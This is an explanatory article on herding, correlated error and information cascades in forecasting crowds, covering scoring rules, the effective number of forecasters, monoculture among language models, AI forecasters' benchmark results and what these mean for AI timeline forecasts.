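# Herding and Correlated Error in Forecasting Crowds, and What They Mean for AI Timeline Forecasts

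## How forecasting crowds work and why independence matters

A forecasting crowd is a group of people or computer programs that forecast the same event and whose forecasts are combined into one. The combined forecast, or aggregate, may be an average, a median or a market price, and it is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Combining helps because members know different things and make different mistakes, so it helps little if they all took their forecasts from the same source.

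Most forecasts in this field are probabilities. Metaculus, an online platform on which anyone can forecast, words its questions so that it is clear beforehand which outcomes would count, and its users answer yes-or-no questions with a percentage. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* gives the example of a user who puts the chance of a war between the United States and China before 2035 at 10%. Whether or not a war happens, the outcome alone would not show whether that forecast was right. Of all the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance, about one in ten should happen. Forecasters who meet this standard are well calibrated. Judging anyone's skill therefore takes dozens of questions, preferably hundreds.

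### Polls, tournaments and markets

The simplest forecasting crowd is a poll. An organiser sends a question to a list of forecasters, each answers alone, and the organiser takes the mean or the median (the middle answer in order of size). If five people answer 5%, 6%, 7%, 8% and 60%, the median is 7% and the mean is about 17%. The median keeps one badly wrong answer from distorting the result, but it also discards most of the information in the fifth person's answer, and that person may be the only one with relevant knowledge.

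In a tournament, questions stay open for days or months, forecasters revise their answers as news comes in, and the organiser ranks the forecasters by score at the end. Metaculus runs many tournaments and displays a running community prediction on each question, by default a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, this aggregate does better than most of its contributors because it is less noisy, less biased and updated more often. A user could therefore earn decent scores just by copying it, so Metaculus hides it for an initial period on many tournament questions.

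A prediction market combines forecasts through trading instead of averaging. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, and that it sells for 30 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 40% likely expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, so she buys, which pushes the price up. When no one expects to profit from further trading, the price is roughly the market's probability for the event, though fees and the cost of tying up money also affect it. A market gives more weight to traders who bet more money, while a poll counts everyone equally. A poll can also keep its members from seeing one another's views, but a market cannot, because every trader looks at the price first.

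These kinds of crowds have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often the events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Matching the overall rate is a fairly modest standard, since a forecaster can meet it by giving every question in a class the same well-chosen probability. The bias is more interesting here because a whole crowd erred in the same direction.

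### How to score a forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists two common choices for yes-or-no events, the Brier score and the log score.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that happened, and 30% and 60% to two that did not, has squared differences of 0.04, 0.09 and 0.36. Her Brier score is their mean, about 0.16. She would have scored 0.25 if she had answered 50% each time, and 0 if she had given 100% to the event that happened and 0% to the other two.

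Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Metaculus illustrates the problem with a simpler rule, under which the score is just the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Before the roll of a fair die, an honest forecaster gives a six about 17%. Under the simpler rule, her expected score is 0.72 if she reports that and 0.80 if she reports 5%, so she does better by exaggerating. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting exactly what she believes. The Brier score is proper. If she believes the probability is *q* and reports *p*, her expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* = *q*.

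The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. It is also proper, but higher scores are better, and the best possible score on a yes-or-no question is 0. It differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes overconfidence. Moving from 99% to 99.9% raises a forecaster's score by about 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it does not. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens scores minus infinity, which is why Metaculus restricts yes-or-no forecasts to the range from 0.1% to 99.9%.

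Both scores depend heavily on how hard the questions were. Someone who correctly gives a fair coin 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25 every time and could not honestly do better. Metaculus adjusts for difficulty with the peer score, which compares people who answered the same question. It is the average difference between one forecaster's log score and each of the others', multiplied by 100. If three people gave 80%, 60% and 50% to an event that happened, their peer scores are about +38, −5 and −33. The scores on any question add up to zero, so a positive one means the forecaster did better than the rest on average. A forecaster can get a positive score without contributing anything, because the community prediction itself has a positive peer score, and so, on average, would a person who submitted it as her own.

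### Which mistakes cancel

Suppose four analysts, each working from different evidence, forecast how many cars a manufacturer will deliver next quarter. They forecast 370,000, 395,000, 415,000 and 430,000, and the true figure turns out to be 400,000. On average they miss by 20,000. The mean of their forecasts is 402,500, which misses by only 2,500, because the errors of the two low forecasts mostly cancel those of the two high ones.

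Now suppose all four analysts had started from the same trade report, which overstated orders by 40,000. Their forecasts become 410,000, 435,000, 455,000 and 470,000, and the mean misses by 42,500. The individual mistakes still cancel as before, but the shared one remains in the average. Adding a hundred more analysts who had read the report would reduce the miss only to about 40,000. When mistakes are unrelated, the typical error of an average falls with the square root of the number of forecasters, so four times as many people halve it. Shared mistakes keep the error from falling below a certain level, which depends on how strongly the errors are correlated.

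In both sets of forecasts, the highest is 60,000 cars above the lowest, so nobody could tell from the numbers alone which group had the bad report. The spread of a set of forecasts, whether wide or narrow, therefore does not prove whether the forecasters were independent.

Forecasters can agree because they all have the same good evidence. Astronomers give the same date for the next solar eclipse, and their agreement is no reason to trust them less. Forecasters can also agree because they copy one another, as when a Metaculus user submits the community prediction. Copied forecasts add no new information. Forecasters can also agree because they relied on the same flawed source, as when several analysts use the same faulty trade report. These analysts haven't copied one another, and they may all sincerely believe that they worked independently.

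In practice it can be hard to tell which of these has happened. For example, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from July 2026, reports asking two commercial AI systems for the chance that the rate of common colds would fall by half by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%. A human with an excellent forecasting record then put it at 5% to 10%. All three may have correctly weighed the same facts, such as the two hundred or more viruses that cause colds and the fifty years of failed vaccine work, or the two AI systems may have read the same web pages and would have missed the same thing. The answers would look alike either way, and the outcome, which might help to decide between the explanations, won't be known until 2040.

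### AI forecasters and how good they are

Those two systems are AI forecasters, which are language models that give probabilities for future events, usually using search tools and a fixed procedure. A bot is an AI forecaster that submits its forecasts automatically. The program around the model, called a scaffold, takes it through a long research process. For the question about colds, one system started several subagents, cited 212 sources, finished in five minutes and cost $8. A system built by Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and filters it, and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then analyses their reasoning and produces the final forecast.

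Testing such a system on past events is risky because of two kinds of leak that Xu and colleagues distinguish. The material the system retrieves may contain information from after the forecast date, or the answer may have been in the model's training data. Tournaments on events that have not yet happened avoid both. Metaculus has run a series of these since 2024, now called FutureEval, to compare a team of its ten professional forecasters with a team of the best bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) analyses the spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus picked the ten bots for that tournament by their results on questions that the professionals did not answer, then compared the two teams' aggregate forecasts on 99 other questions. It kept the professionals' forecasts hidden so that no bot could copy them.

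The head-to-head score in the table is in effect a peer score with two contestants. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 would mean that the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome was about 82% as high as the professionals'. The newest figure, from December 2026, comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

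| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

The bots made no visible progress against the professionals for a year, and then most of the gap disappeared. The last two results do not prove that the groups are equal, but the spring interval is consistent with only a small difference in either direction. The best individual humans still did better than the best individual bots, with nine of the ten professionals finishing above every bot in the spring and four of the ten doing so in the summer.

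In the summer results, the score dropped from −0.26 to −12.08 when Wilson combined all 274 bots instead of the top ten. Part of the reason must be that most of the added bots were worse forecasters. But if their mistakes had been unrelated, many should have cancelled out, so the weaker bots may have made similar mistakes. We can't separate these two explanations using the team scores alone.

ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose records in forecasting tournaments place them among the most accurate forecasters known. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked highest among them. On questions taken from markets and forecasting platforms, it was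 also the first AI system to place above the superforecasters' median.

Good Judgment, a company that supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputed the announcement in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts used in the comparison dated from July 2024 and came from individuals who worked largely alone and seldom updated, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its human baseline is old and planned a new round for the autumn. Good Judgment had a commercial interest in the answer, but its objection is fair for ForecastBench. It applies less to the Metaculus results, because there the professionals forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots. Good Judgment had cited the Metaculus tournaments in its own favour because the professionals had been winning them by a large margin,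 but after Wilson's two later analyses the tournaments no longer support its case. Its other objection, that nobody had examined whether the top systems were making their own forecasts or repeating market prices, holds up better.

The best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people on short-range questions about politics, economics and similar topics. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a skilled forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, attributes their success mainly to speed and capacity. An agent can do in half an hour the research that would take de Neufville a week, including reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. It is not yet known whether the skill carries over to other kinds of question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) treats that as the main thing left to find out, starting with conditional questions of the form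 "if this happens, how likely is that?"

### AI timelines

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as being able to do any job that a person can do remotely. A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years, for example giving a 10% chance by 2029, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2060.

Policymakers have practical reasons to want such forecasts, and official bodies have begun to use them. Setting up a regulator, training its inspectors or changing a school curriculum takes years, and the value of this work depends on finishing it before the technology arrives. The early end of the range may matter more to policymakers than the middle. A 10% chance that the technology arrives by 2029 might persuade a minister not to wait, even if waiting would seem reasonable given the median of 2035 alone.

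Timelines are also about the hardest forecasts to check. Most won't resolve for years, so nobody can yet give them a Brier score, and even once the date arrives, experts can disagree about whether AI has reached the level in question. Skill on other questions is an uncertain guide. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence on how AI forecasters handle long-term and very unusual events, and that AI experts have in the past predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters did. Without a track record, readers are likely to find some reassurance in agreement among several forecasts. Ten published timelines that cluster around the same year are strong evidence if ten groups reached them independently, but they amount to little more than one forecast if nine of the groups started from the tenth's estimate.

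## How shared error limits what a crowd can know

Most real crowds lie somewhere between the car analysts who all relied on one faulty trade report and a group of fully independent forecasters. Adding another member to such a crowd often helps surprisingly little.

### The variance of an average

Suppose *n* forecasters answer many questions, and call the difference between a forecast and the truth its error. Assume for now that nobody is too high or too low on average, and that everyone's errors have the same variance *s*², which is then the average squared error. Any two forecasters' errors have a correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

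The error of the crowd's average is the sum of the *n* errors divided by *n*. Squaring the sum produces *n* products of an error with itself, which average *s*² each, and *n*(*n* − 1) products of two different people's errors, which average *rs*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Adding forecasters shrinks only the second term in the last brackets. If *r* is 0, the variance is *s*²/*n*, which falls towards zero as *n* grows. If *r* is 1, the variance is *s*² and the crowd is no better than one member. If *r* is between 0 and 1, the variance falls towards *rs*² but never below it.

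This variance is easier to interpret as an equivalent number of independent forecasters. The average of *m* independent forecasts would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting this equal to the variance above and solving for *m* gives the effective number of forecasters, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), which approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 forecasters are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and increasing the crowd to a million barely raises that number.

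| Correlation between errors | Effective number with 5 forecasters | With 10 | With 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Most of the benefit of a larger crowd comes from the first few people. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula to simulated markets whose traders were copies of one language model. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of traders rose from 5 to 40.

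Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of positively correlated sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and they found the upper bounds on its precision "remarkably low". They also found that, for someone making a decision, the value of each further source can fall rapidly, and even an unlimited supply can be worth much less than knowing the truth.

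Low correlation can therefore matter more than individual skill. For example, an accurate group's errors might have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, while a less accurate group's errors have a variance of 1.5 and a correlation of 0.1. The accurate group does better with one forecaster from each, and also with the average of two (a variance of 0.75 against 0.83). With three from each, the less accurate group's average has the lower variance, and with a hundred the difference is 0.16 against 0.51. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* derives a similar rule for mixed groups. The most accurate type of forecaster should form the majority of a small group, while the type whose members' errors vary together least should dominate a large one.

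The same problem affects voting. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is independently right more than half the time, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the electorate grows. With 101 independent voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Suppose instead that on half of all questions everyone follows the same newspaper, which is also right 60% of the time. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the correlation between votes is now 0.5, and no electorate, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time. Ladha's 1991 working paper, *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes*, showed that the theorem's conclusion still holds if the average correlation is small enough.

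All these limits apply to votes and plain averages. When forecasters are equally accurate and equally correlated, no other weighting beats the plain average, but when they differ, strong correlation can in theory help. Suppose one forecaster's errors are typically 1 point and another's 2 points, with a correlation of 0.99. The second error is then nearly always about twice the first, so doubling the first forecast and subtracting the second removes most of the error. On paper, the best combination is worth 13 independent forecasters of the better kind. But its weights depend on the correlation, which nobody knows exactly, and if it were really 0.8, the same weights would do worse than the better forecaster alone. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, showed that Clemen and Winkler's formula gives "bizarre results" as it nears such extremes, but they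 agreed that another correlated expert adds very little in more usual cases.

A plain average can also waste information that the members have. When people reach the same conclusion from different evidence, their combined evidence may justify a more extreme probability than any of them gave. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* proves that an aggregate can't make full use of such evidence if it always lies strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts.

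So far we have assumed that errors average zero. If every forecaster is also too high by the same amount *b*, the average is too high by *b* as well, and its mean squared error is *b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]. Suppose 100 independent forecasters have errors that typically vary by 10 percentage points around a common bias of 5 points. Averaging reduces the random part to 1 point and leaves all 5 points of the bias. This bias doesn't change the correlation *r*, which measures only whether errors rise and fall together. A constant bias is easy to correct once there are enough resolved questions to estimate it, but forecasters of distant events, including AI timelines, mostly don't have enough.

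### Why more spread does not mean more accuracy

Estimating a correlation also takes many resolved questions, so it would be convenient to judge a crowd by how much its members disagree instead. A well-known identity seems to support this. For any set of forecasts of one question, the squared error of their mean equals their average squared error minus their spread, which is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, credit the identity to Krogh and Vedelsby, who published it in 1994 for groups of neural networks. Social scientists know it as Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem.

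Each forecast's error is its distance from the mean forecast plus the error of the mean. When we square this sum and average it over the forecasters, the cross term disappears because the distances from the mean add up to zero. The average squared error is therefore the spread of the forecasts plus the squared error of their mean.

Suppose three people give probabilities of 50%, 70% and 90% to an event that then happens. Their squared errors are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. The mean forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09, which equals that average minus the spread of 0.027. Since the spread can't be negative, the mean never does worse than the members do on average. It can still do worse than most of them, as Reia and Fontanari's *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) emphasizes. If four people say 90% and one says 10%, the mean is 74%, so if the event happens, the four who said 90%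 all do better than the mean.

Changing the spread usually changes the individual errors too, so the minus sign in front of the spread in the identity doesn't prove that a more diverse crowd is more accurate. Readers sometimes take it as proof, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) tests this misreading by experiment. If the three people had said 60%, 70% and 80%, their spread would have been a quarter as large, but the mean would still have been 70%, with the same error. In a numerical example from *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), the spread rises from 0.04 to 0.14 while the squared error grows more than fortyfold.

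By the variance formula, the expected spread of a large crowd without a common bias is close to *s*²(1 − *r*), and the expected squared error of its mean is close to *s*²*r*. If *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.5, both are 0.5. If the correlation then falls to 0.2, the spread rises to 0.8 and the crowd's squared error drops to 0.2. If the correlation instead stays at 0.5 and the individuals get worse, with *s*² = 1.6, the spread also rises to 0.8, but so does the crowd's squared error. As with the car analysts, someone who saw only the forecasts could not tell which crowd was which.

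Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, uses "diversity" to mean weakly correlated errors, and notes that Reia and Fontanari found forecasting data in which a wider spread of forecasts went with larger crowd errors. Douven used a statistical method to learn how much weight to give each of 15 language models. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were less like the others' (a rank correlation of 0.48), and had almost no relation to a model's individual accuracy. With only 94 test questions, this result is suggestive at best, but it is evidence about errors, which the spread of forecasts alone can't provide.

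### Chance in the event looks like shared error

The correlation in the formulas is between mistakes of judgment. What researchers can measure is the difference between a forecast and what happened, and on yes-or-no questions this includes a good deal of luck. Someone who gives 30% to an event with a true chance of 30% has made no mistake, yet her measured error will be either 0.3 or −0.7. For any forecast:

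forecast − outcome = (forecast − true chance) + (true chance − outcome)

The first part is the forecaster's misjudgment. The second is outcome noise, which is the same for everyone who answered the question. If an unlikely event happens, everyone's forecast looks too low.

Suppose outcome noise has a variance of 0.12 across a set of questions, as it would if about half were toss-ups and the rest nearly certain. Suppose also that the forecasters' misjudgments are independent and have a variance of 0.04. Each forecaster's measured errors then have a variance of 0.16. Two forecasters share only the outcome noise, so the correlation between their measured errors is 0.12/0.16, or 0.75.

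Averaging ten of these forecasters cuts the variance of the misjudgment from 0.04 to 0.004, as expected for ten independent people. Their average Brier score falls only from 0.16 to 0.124, because 0.12 of it does not come from misjudgment. Putting the measured correlation of 0.75 into the formula for the effective number would wrongly make the ten worth 1.3 independent forecasters, and a crowd of any size worth at most 1.33. If their misjudgments had a correlation of 0.5, the measured correlation would be 0.875. On these questions, the measured correlation ranges from 0.75 when misjudgments are independent to 1 when forecasts are identical.

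A crowd's results may thus stop improving as it grows even when its members are independent. Metaculus describes an analysis of its community predictions which concluded that ten forecasters are in practice not much less reliable than thirty. This need not mean that shared error sets a low ceiling, because in the example above, going from ten independent forecasters to thirty would improve the Brier score by less than 0.003, which would be hard to detect. Metaculus adds that the questions with few forecasters may have been harder, which would distort the comparison.

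Subtracting one person's error from another's on the same event removes outcome noise, leaving only the difference between their forecasts. But it also removes any misjudgment they share. To separate shared misjudgment from luck, a researcher needs some estimate of the event's true probability.

The true chance depends partly on how we define it. It might mean the probability someone would give after making perfect use of everything public at the time. Suppose the decisive evidence was in an Amharic newspaper that none of the forecasters read. They all misjudged the question in the same way if the newspaper counts as public information, but were all unlucky if it doesn't. This choice changes the estimated correlation between misjudgments, even though the recorded forecasts and outcomes stay the same.

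### How the baseline changes the answer

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same difficulty in studies of how similar AI models are. Many researchers have reported that separately trained models agree too often, a condition they call monoculture. This judgment requires a baseline for how often independent models would agree, and a common baseline uses only accuracy. If two independent models each answer 80% of questions correctly, both should be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so they should agree on 68%.

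Now suppose half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and on the other half each is right 60% of the time, independently of the other. Each model still scores 80%, but they agree on 76% of the questions. The additional eight points arise only because some questions are harder than others.

The first of Jo and colleagues' two experiments tested how much this matters in real data. They used the results of 72 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from HELM, a collection of benchmarks. They also used the results of 451 models, mostly open-weight (which anyone can download), on 11,994 harder questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. They estimated each model's chance of answering correctly with item response theory, a method from educational testing. One version considered only the model's ability, and the other also considered the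 question's difficulty. For both versions, they subtracted the estimated chance from the actual result (1 if correct, 0 if not) and calculated how strongly the remainders were correlated between pairs of models.

With difficulty held constant, the residuals were strongly correlated, much as in two earlier studies that had reported monoculture. When difficulty could vary, the correlations shrank substantially, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

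This doesn't prove that the models were independent. Jo and colleagues treated each possible answer to a question as a separate item with its own difficulty, so if nearly every model chose the same wrong answer, their method could attribute this to the difficulty of rejecting that answer. Someone worried about monoculture could reasonably reply that their concern was always about wrong answers that all models tend to choose.

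They also prove that statistics alone can't settle the dispute. Any pattern of right and wrong answers, even one produced by copying, fits some baseline in which the models' results are independent within each type of question. For two models, four types are enough: questions both get right, questions both get wrong, questions only the first gets right, and questions only the second gets right. Within each type the results never vary, so no correlation remains. That baseline isn't an acceptable explanation, but less extreme ones have a similar effect. In both datasets, the remaining correlations tended towards zero as Jo and colleagues allowed for more dimensions of ability. Researchers therefore have to decide beforehand, from what they know about the models and questions, which kinds of agreement their baseline may explain away.

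In the second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the baseline with varying difficulty and changed which models they compared. They trained 57 simpler models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, 15 were neural networks and 2 were logistic regressions. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the correlations looked like noise, even though the forests all work in much the same way and would be expected to make similar mistakes. The correlations became visible only as the researchers added the other models and then 25 artificial ones that were right or wrong at random. OpenAI's models in the HELM data also appeared uncorrelated when analysed alone, but that changed as the researchers added other companies' models.

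The method has to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers. If only forests take part, a question they all get wrong looks hard. If neural networks are added and get it right, the estimated difficulty falls, and the forests' shared failure shows up as correlation. A very uniform group of models can therefore look independent because there are no different models to compare it with.

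A single scale of ability describes the HELM models well. Jo and colleagues say they can't tell whether these models are independent once ability and difficulty are accounted for, or too similar for their shared mistakes to stand out. The Hugging Face models fall into two clusters, which seem to correspond to developer and model family and have little to do with overall accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some monoculture among these models. The low effective numbers that Begin and colleagues report are open to the same doubt as the early estimates, because they come from right and wrong answers with no allowance for difficulty.

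A missed forecast does the same harm to someone relying on it whether the question was hard or the crowd's members shared a blind spot, but the cause matters when deciding whom to add. More varied forecasters won't help with a question that nobody could have answered better, but they may help a great deal with one that was hard only for people who use one model or read one source. To find out which kind of question it was, researchers have to put the same questions to a different kind of forecaster, as Jo and colleagues did by adding neural networks to the forests.

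## What happens when forecasters copy one another

Forecasters who read the same flawed report share its mistakes, even if they never meet. They can also copy mistakes from one another. Copying can be reasonable, because someone who knows little about a question will usually improve her forecast by moving it towards what others have said. But the further she moves it, the less new information her forecast gives the next person.

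### How a cascade starts

Two papers from 1992 showed that people who all reason correctly can still follow one another into a mistake. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) gives the example of two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. A hundred people arrive one at a time, each with an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A arrives first and goes there. The second person infers the first person's tip from this choice. It cancels her own tip for B, so she goes by the 51% and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was in. All hundred people eat at A, although their tips together make it practically certain that B is better.

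In an information cascade, people rationally ignore what they know and follow earlier choices, so others learn nothing new from later choices. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often cascades settle on the wrong answer. In their simplest model, two answers are equally likely at the start. Each person gets a private signal, which is right with a fixed probability, and sees everyone's earlier choices but not their signals.

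Suppose people are asked in turn whether a bill will pass, and each has a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows her own signal, as Banerjee assumes in the main model. The first person follows her signal. The second does too, because if her signal contradicts the first person's answer, the evidence is evenly balanced. If both have said yes, the third person knows of two signals for yes and has at most one for no, so she says yes whatever her own signal is. The fourth knows that the third person's answer carried no information, and says yes for the same reason. If the first two people disagreed, their signals cancel and the third is in the same position as the first.

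The first two signals are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.09. They differ with probability 0.42, in which case the next two people face the same odds. A cascade is therefore wrong with probability 0.09/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5%. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is 0.42⁵, or about 1.3%.

One person alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so the followers gain from following. But the crowd stops learning almost at once, using about 3.4 signals on average, however many people join. A majority vote of five people who couldn't see one another's answers would be wrong 16.3% of the time, which is nearly as accurate as a cascade of a million people. A majority vote of 101 such people would be wrong less than once in 10,000 questions.

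The result depends on what people do when the evidence for each option is equally strong. Bikhchandani and colleagues assume they flip a coin, so the second person sometimes agrees with the first only by chance, and the third can't tell when this has happened. With signals that are right 70% of the time, their formula gives a wrong cascade in 24.7% of cases, not much better than the 30% error rate of one person using only their own signal.

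Banerjee calls the damage an externality, meaning harm that people do to others without bearing it themselves. If the second diner had always followed her own tip, the third diner would have known of one tip for A and two for B, counting her own. She would have gone to B, and so would everyone after her. Banerjee shows that people who don't yet know their place in the queue may all prefer a rule that stops the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Metaculus similarly hides the community prediction when a question first opens.

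Cascades are also fragile. A newcomer with no signal of her own should put the chance of yes at about 84.5% whether two people or two thousand have already said yes, because the other 1,998 added no information. One public report as informative as a single private signal could break the cascade, since the next person with a contrary signal would then follow that signal instead of the crowd. Bikhchandani and colleagues used this fragility to explain why fashions that seem universal can collapse over very little. They also compared the model with one in which people see earlier signals as well as choices. Behaviour is the same in both until a cascade starts. After that, people in the second version still see new signals, and a long enough run of contrary ones changes what they do.

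### Why stated probabilities reveal more, and still mislead

Forecasters mostly give probabilities, which reveal much more than a yes or a no. In the example, each signal for yes multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, and each signal for no divides them by 7/3. If the first two people have signals for yes, they report 70% and 84%. Asked for a yes or a no, the third person would say yes whatever her signal. Asked for a probability, she would report 93% if her signal agreed with theirs and 70% if it didn't. The fourth person can therefore tell which signal the third had, so no cascade starts.

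If each forecaster reports exactly what they believe and interprets earlier reports correctly, the latest forecast contains all the evidence so far. Averaging it with the earlier forecasts would make it worse, because every forecast reflects the first forecaster's signal, but only the latest reflects the last forecaster's. In this special case, the forecasts depend heavily on one another, but no evidence is lost as long as people use the latest one.

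Real readers find this hard. The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin, in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (2010), studied people who treat each earlier report as if it reflected only that person's private information. Because they overlook that earlier people were also reading reports, they count the same evidence several times. The table shows the difference this makes when the first two of five people have signals for yes and the other three have signals for no.

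| Person | Private signal | Forecast if everyone counts each signal once | Forecast if everyone treats earlier forecasts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | Yes | 84% | 84% |
| 3 | No | 70% | 84% |
| 4 | No | 50% | 97% |
| 5 | No | 30% | 99.9% |

The third person in the last column adds one signal's worth of evidence from the first forecast and two from the second, although those forecasts rest on only two signals between them. She subtracts her own signal and reports 84%. The fourth person also counts her report as new evidence. By the fifth forecast, the first signal has counted eight times and the second four times, while the fifth person's own signal has counted once. The fifth person is almost certain of yes, although the evidence as a whole points slightly towards no.

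Double counting is a worse failure than a cascade. People who understand that they are in a cascade stay at 84.5% confidence, but people who double count become surer with every repetition, even when the private evidence contradicts their view. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds in an endogenous opinion dynamics* (2013) studies whether networks of people with this bias can still learn the truth by exchanging opinions.

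Knowing about the bias isn't enough to fully correct it. To undo the double counting, the fifth person would have to know which forecasts each earlier forecaster had read and how much weight they gave each one. Forecasting platforms rarely collect this information. A trader looking at a market price has much the same problem.

### What copiers do to a mean and a median

The simplest case is a copier, a person or bot that submits the current aggregate as its own forecast. Adding a forecast equal to the mean doesn't change the mean, but the copy does harm when news arrives.

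Suppose a share *c* of all forecasts copy the last mean, *M*, and the rest come from informed people whose forecasts now average *v*. The new mean is *cM* + (1 − *c*)*v*. Subtracting *v* gives the distance that remains:

new mean − *v* = *c*(*M* − *v*)

Each round multiplies the gap by *c*. If 40% of forecasts are copies, a gap of 40 percentage points falls to 16, then 6.4, then about 2.6. If 90% are copies, the gap takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth of its original size. The same equation applies if nobody copies but everyone gives the last mean a weight of *c* and their own view a weight of 1 − *c*.

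A mean that is slow to react does catch up eventually, provided the informed view stops moving. A median may never do so. Let *F* be the share of informed forecasts that lie below the current median. The median stays where it is as long as no more than half of all forecasts lie below it and no more than half lie above it. This requires (1 − *c*)*F* ≤ 0.5 and (1 − *c*)(1 − *F*) ≤ 0.5, which together give:

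(0.5 − *c*)/(1 − *c*) ≤ *F* ≤ 0.5/(1 − *c*)

The median can therefore stick at any value between these two quantiles of the informed forecasts. With 20 copiers among 100 forecasters, the limits are the 37.5% and 62.5% quantiles. Suppose the median was 30%, and that after some news 48 of the 80 informed forecasters are above 30% and 32 are below. The median would rise without the copiers, but their 20 forecasts of 30% take positions 33 to 52 when all the forecasts are sorted from lowest to highest, so the median is still 30%.

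| Share of copiers | Quantiles of the informed forecasts between which a median can stick | Share of a gap that remains in a mean after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% to 56% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 37.5% to 62.5% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 29% to 71% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 17% to 83% | 6.4% |
| 50% | any value | 12.5% |

If news leaves the old median outside the range, the median moves to the nearer edge in one round and stops there. This matters less when the informed forecasts are close together, because that edge is then close to their own median. In that case, a median with fewer than half copiers may even react faster than a mean.

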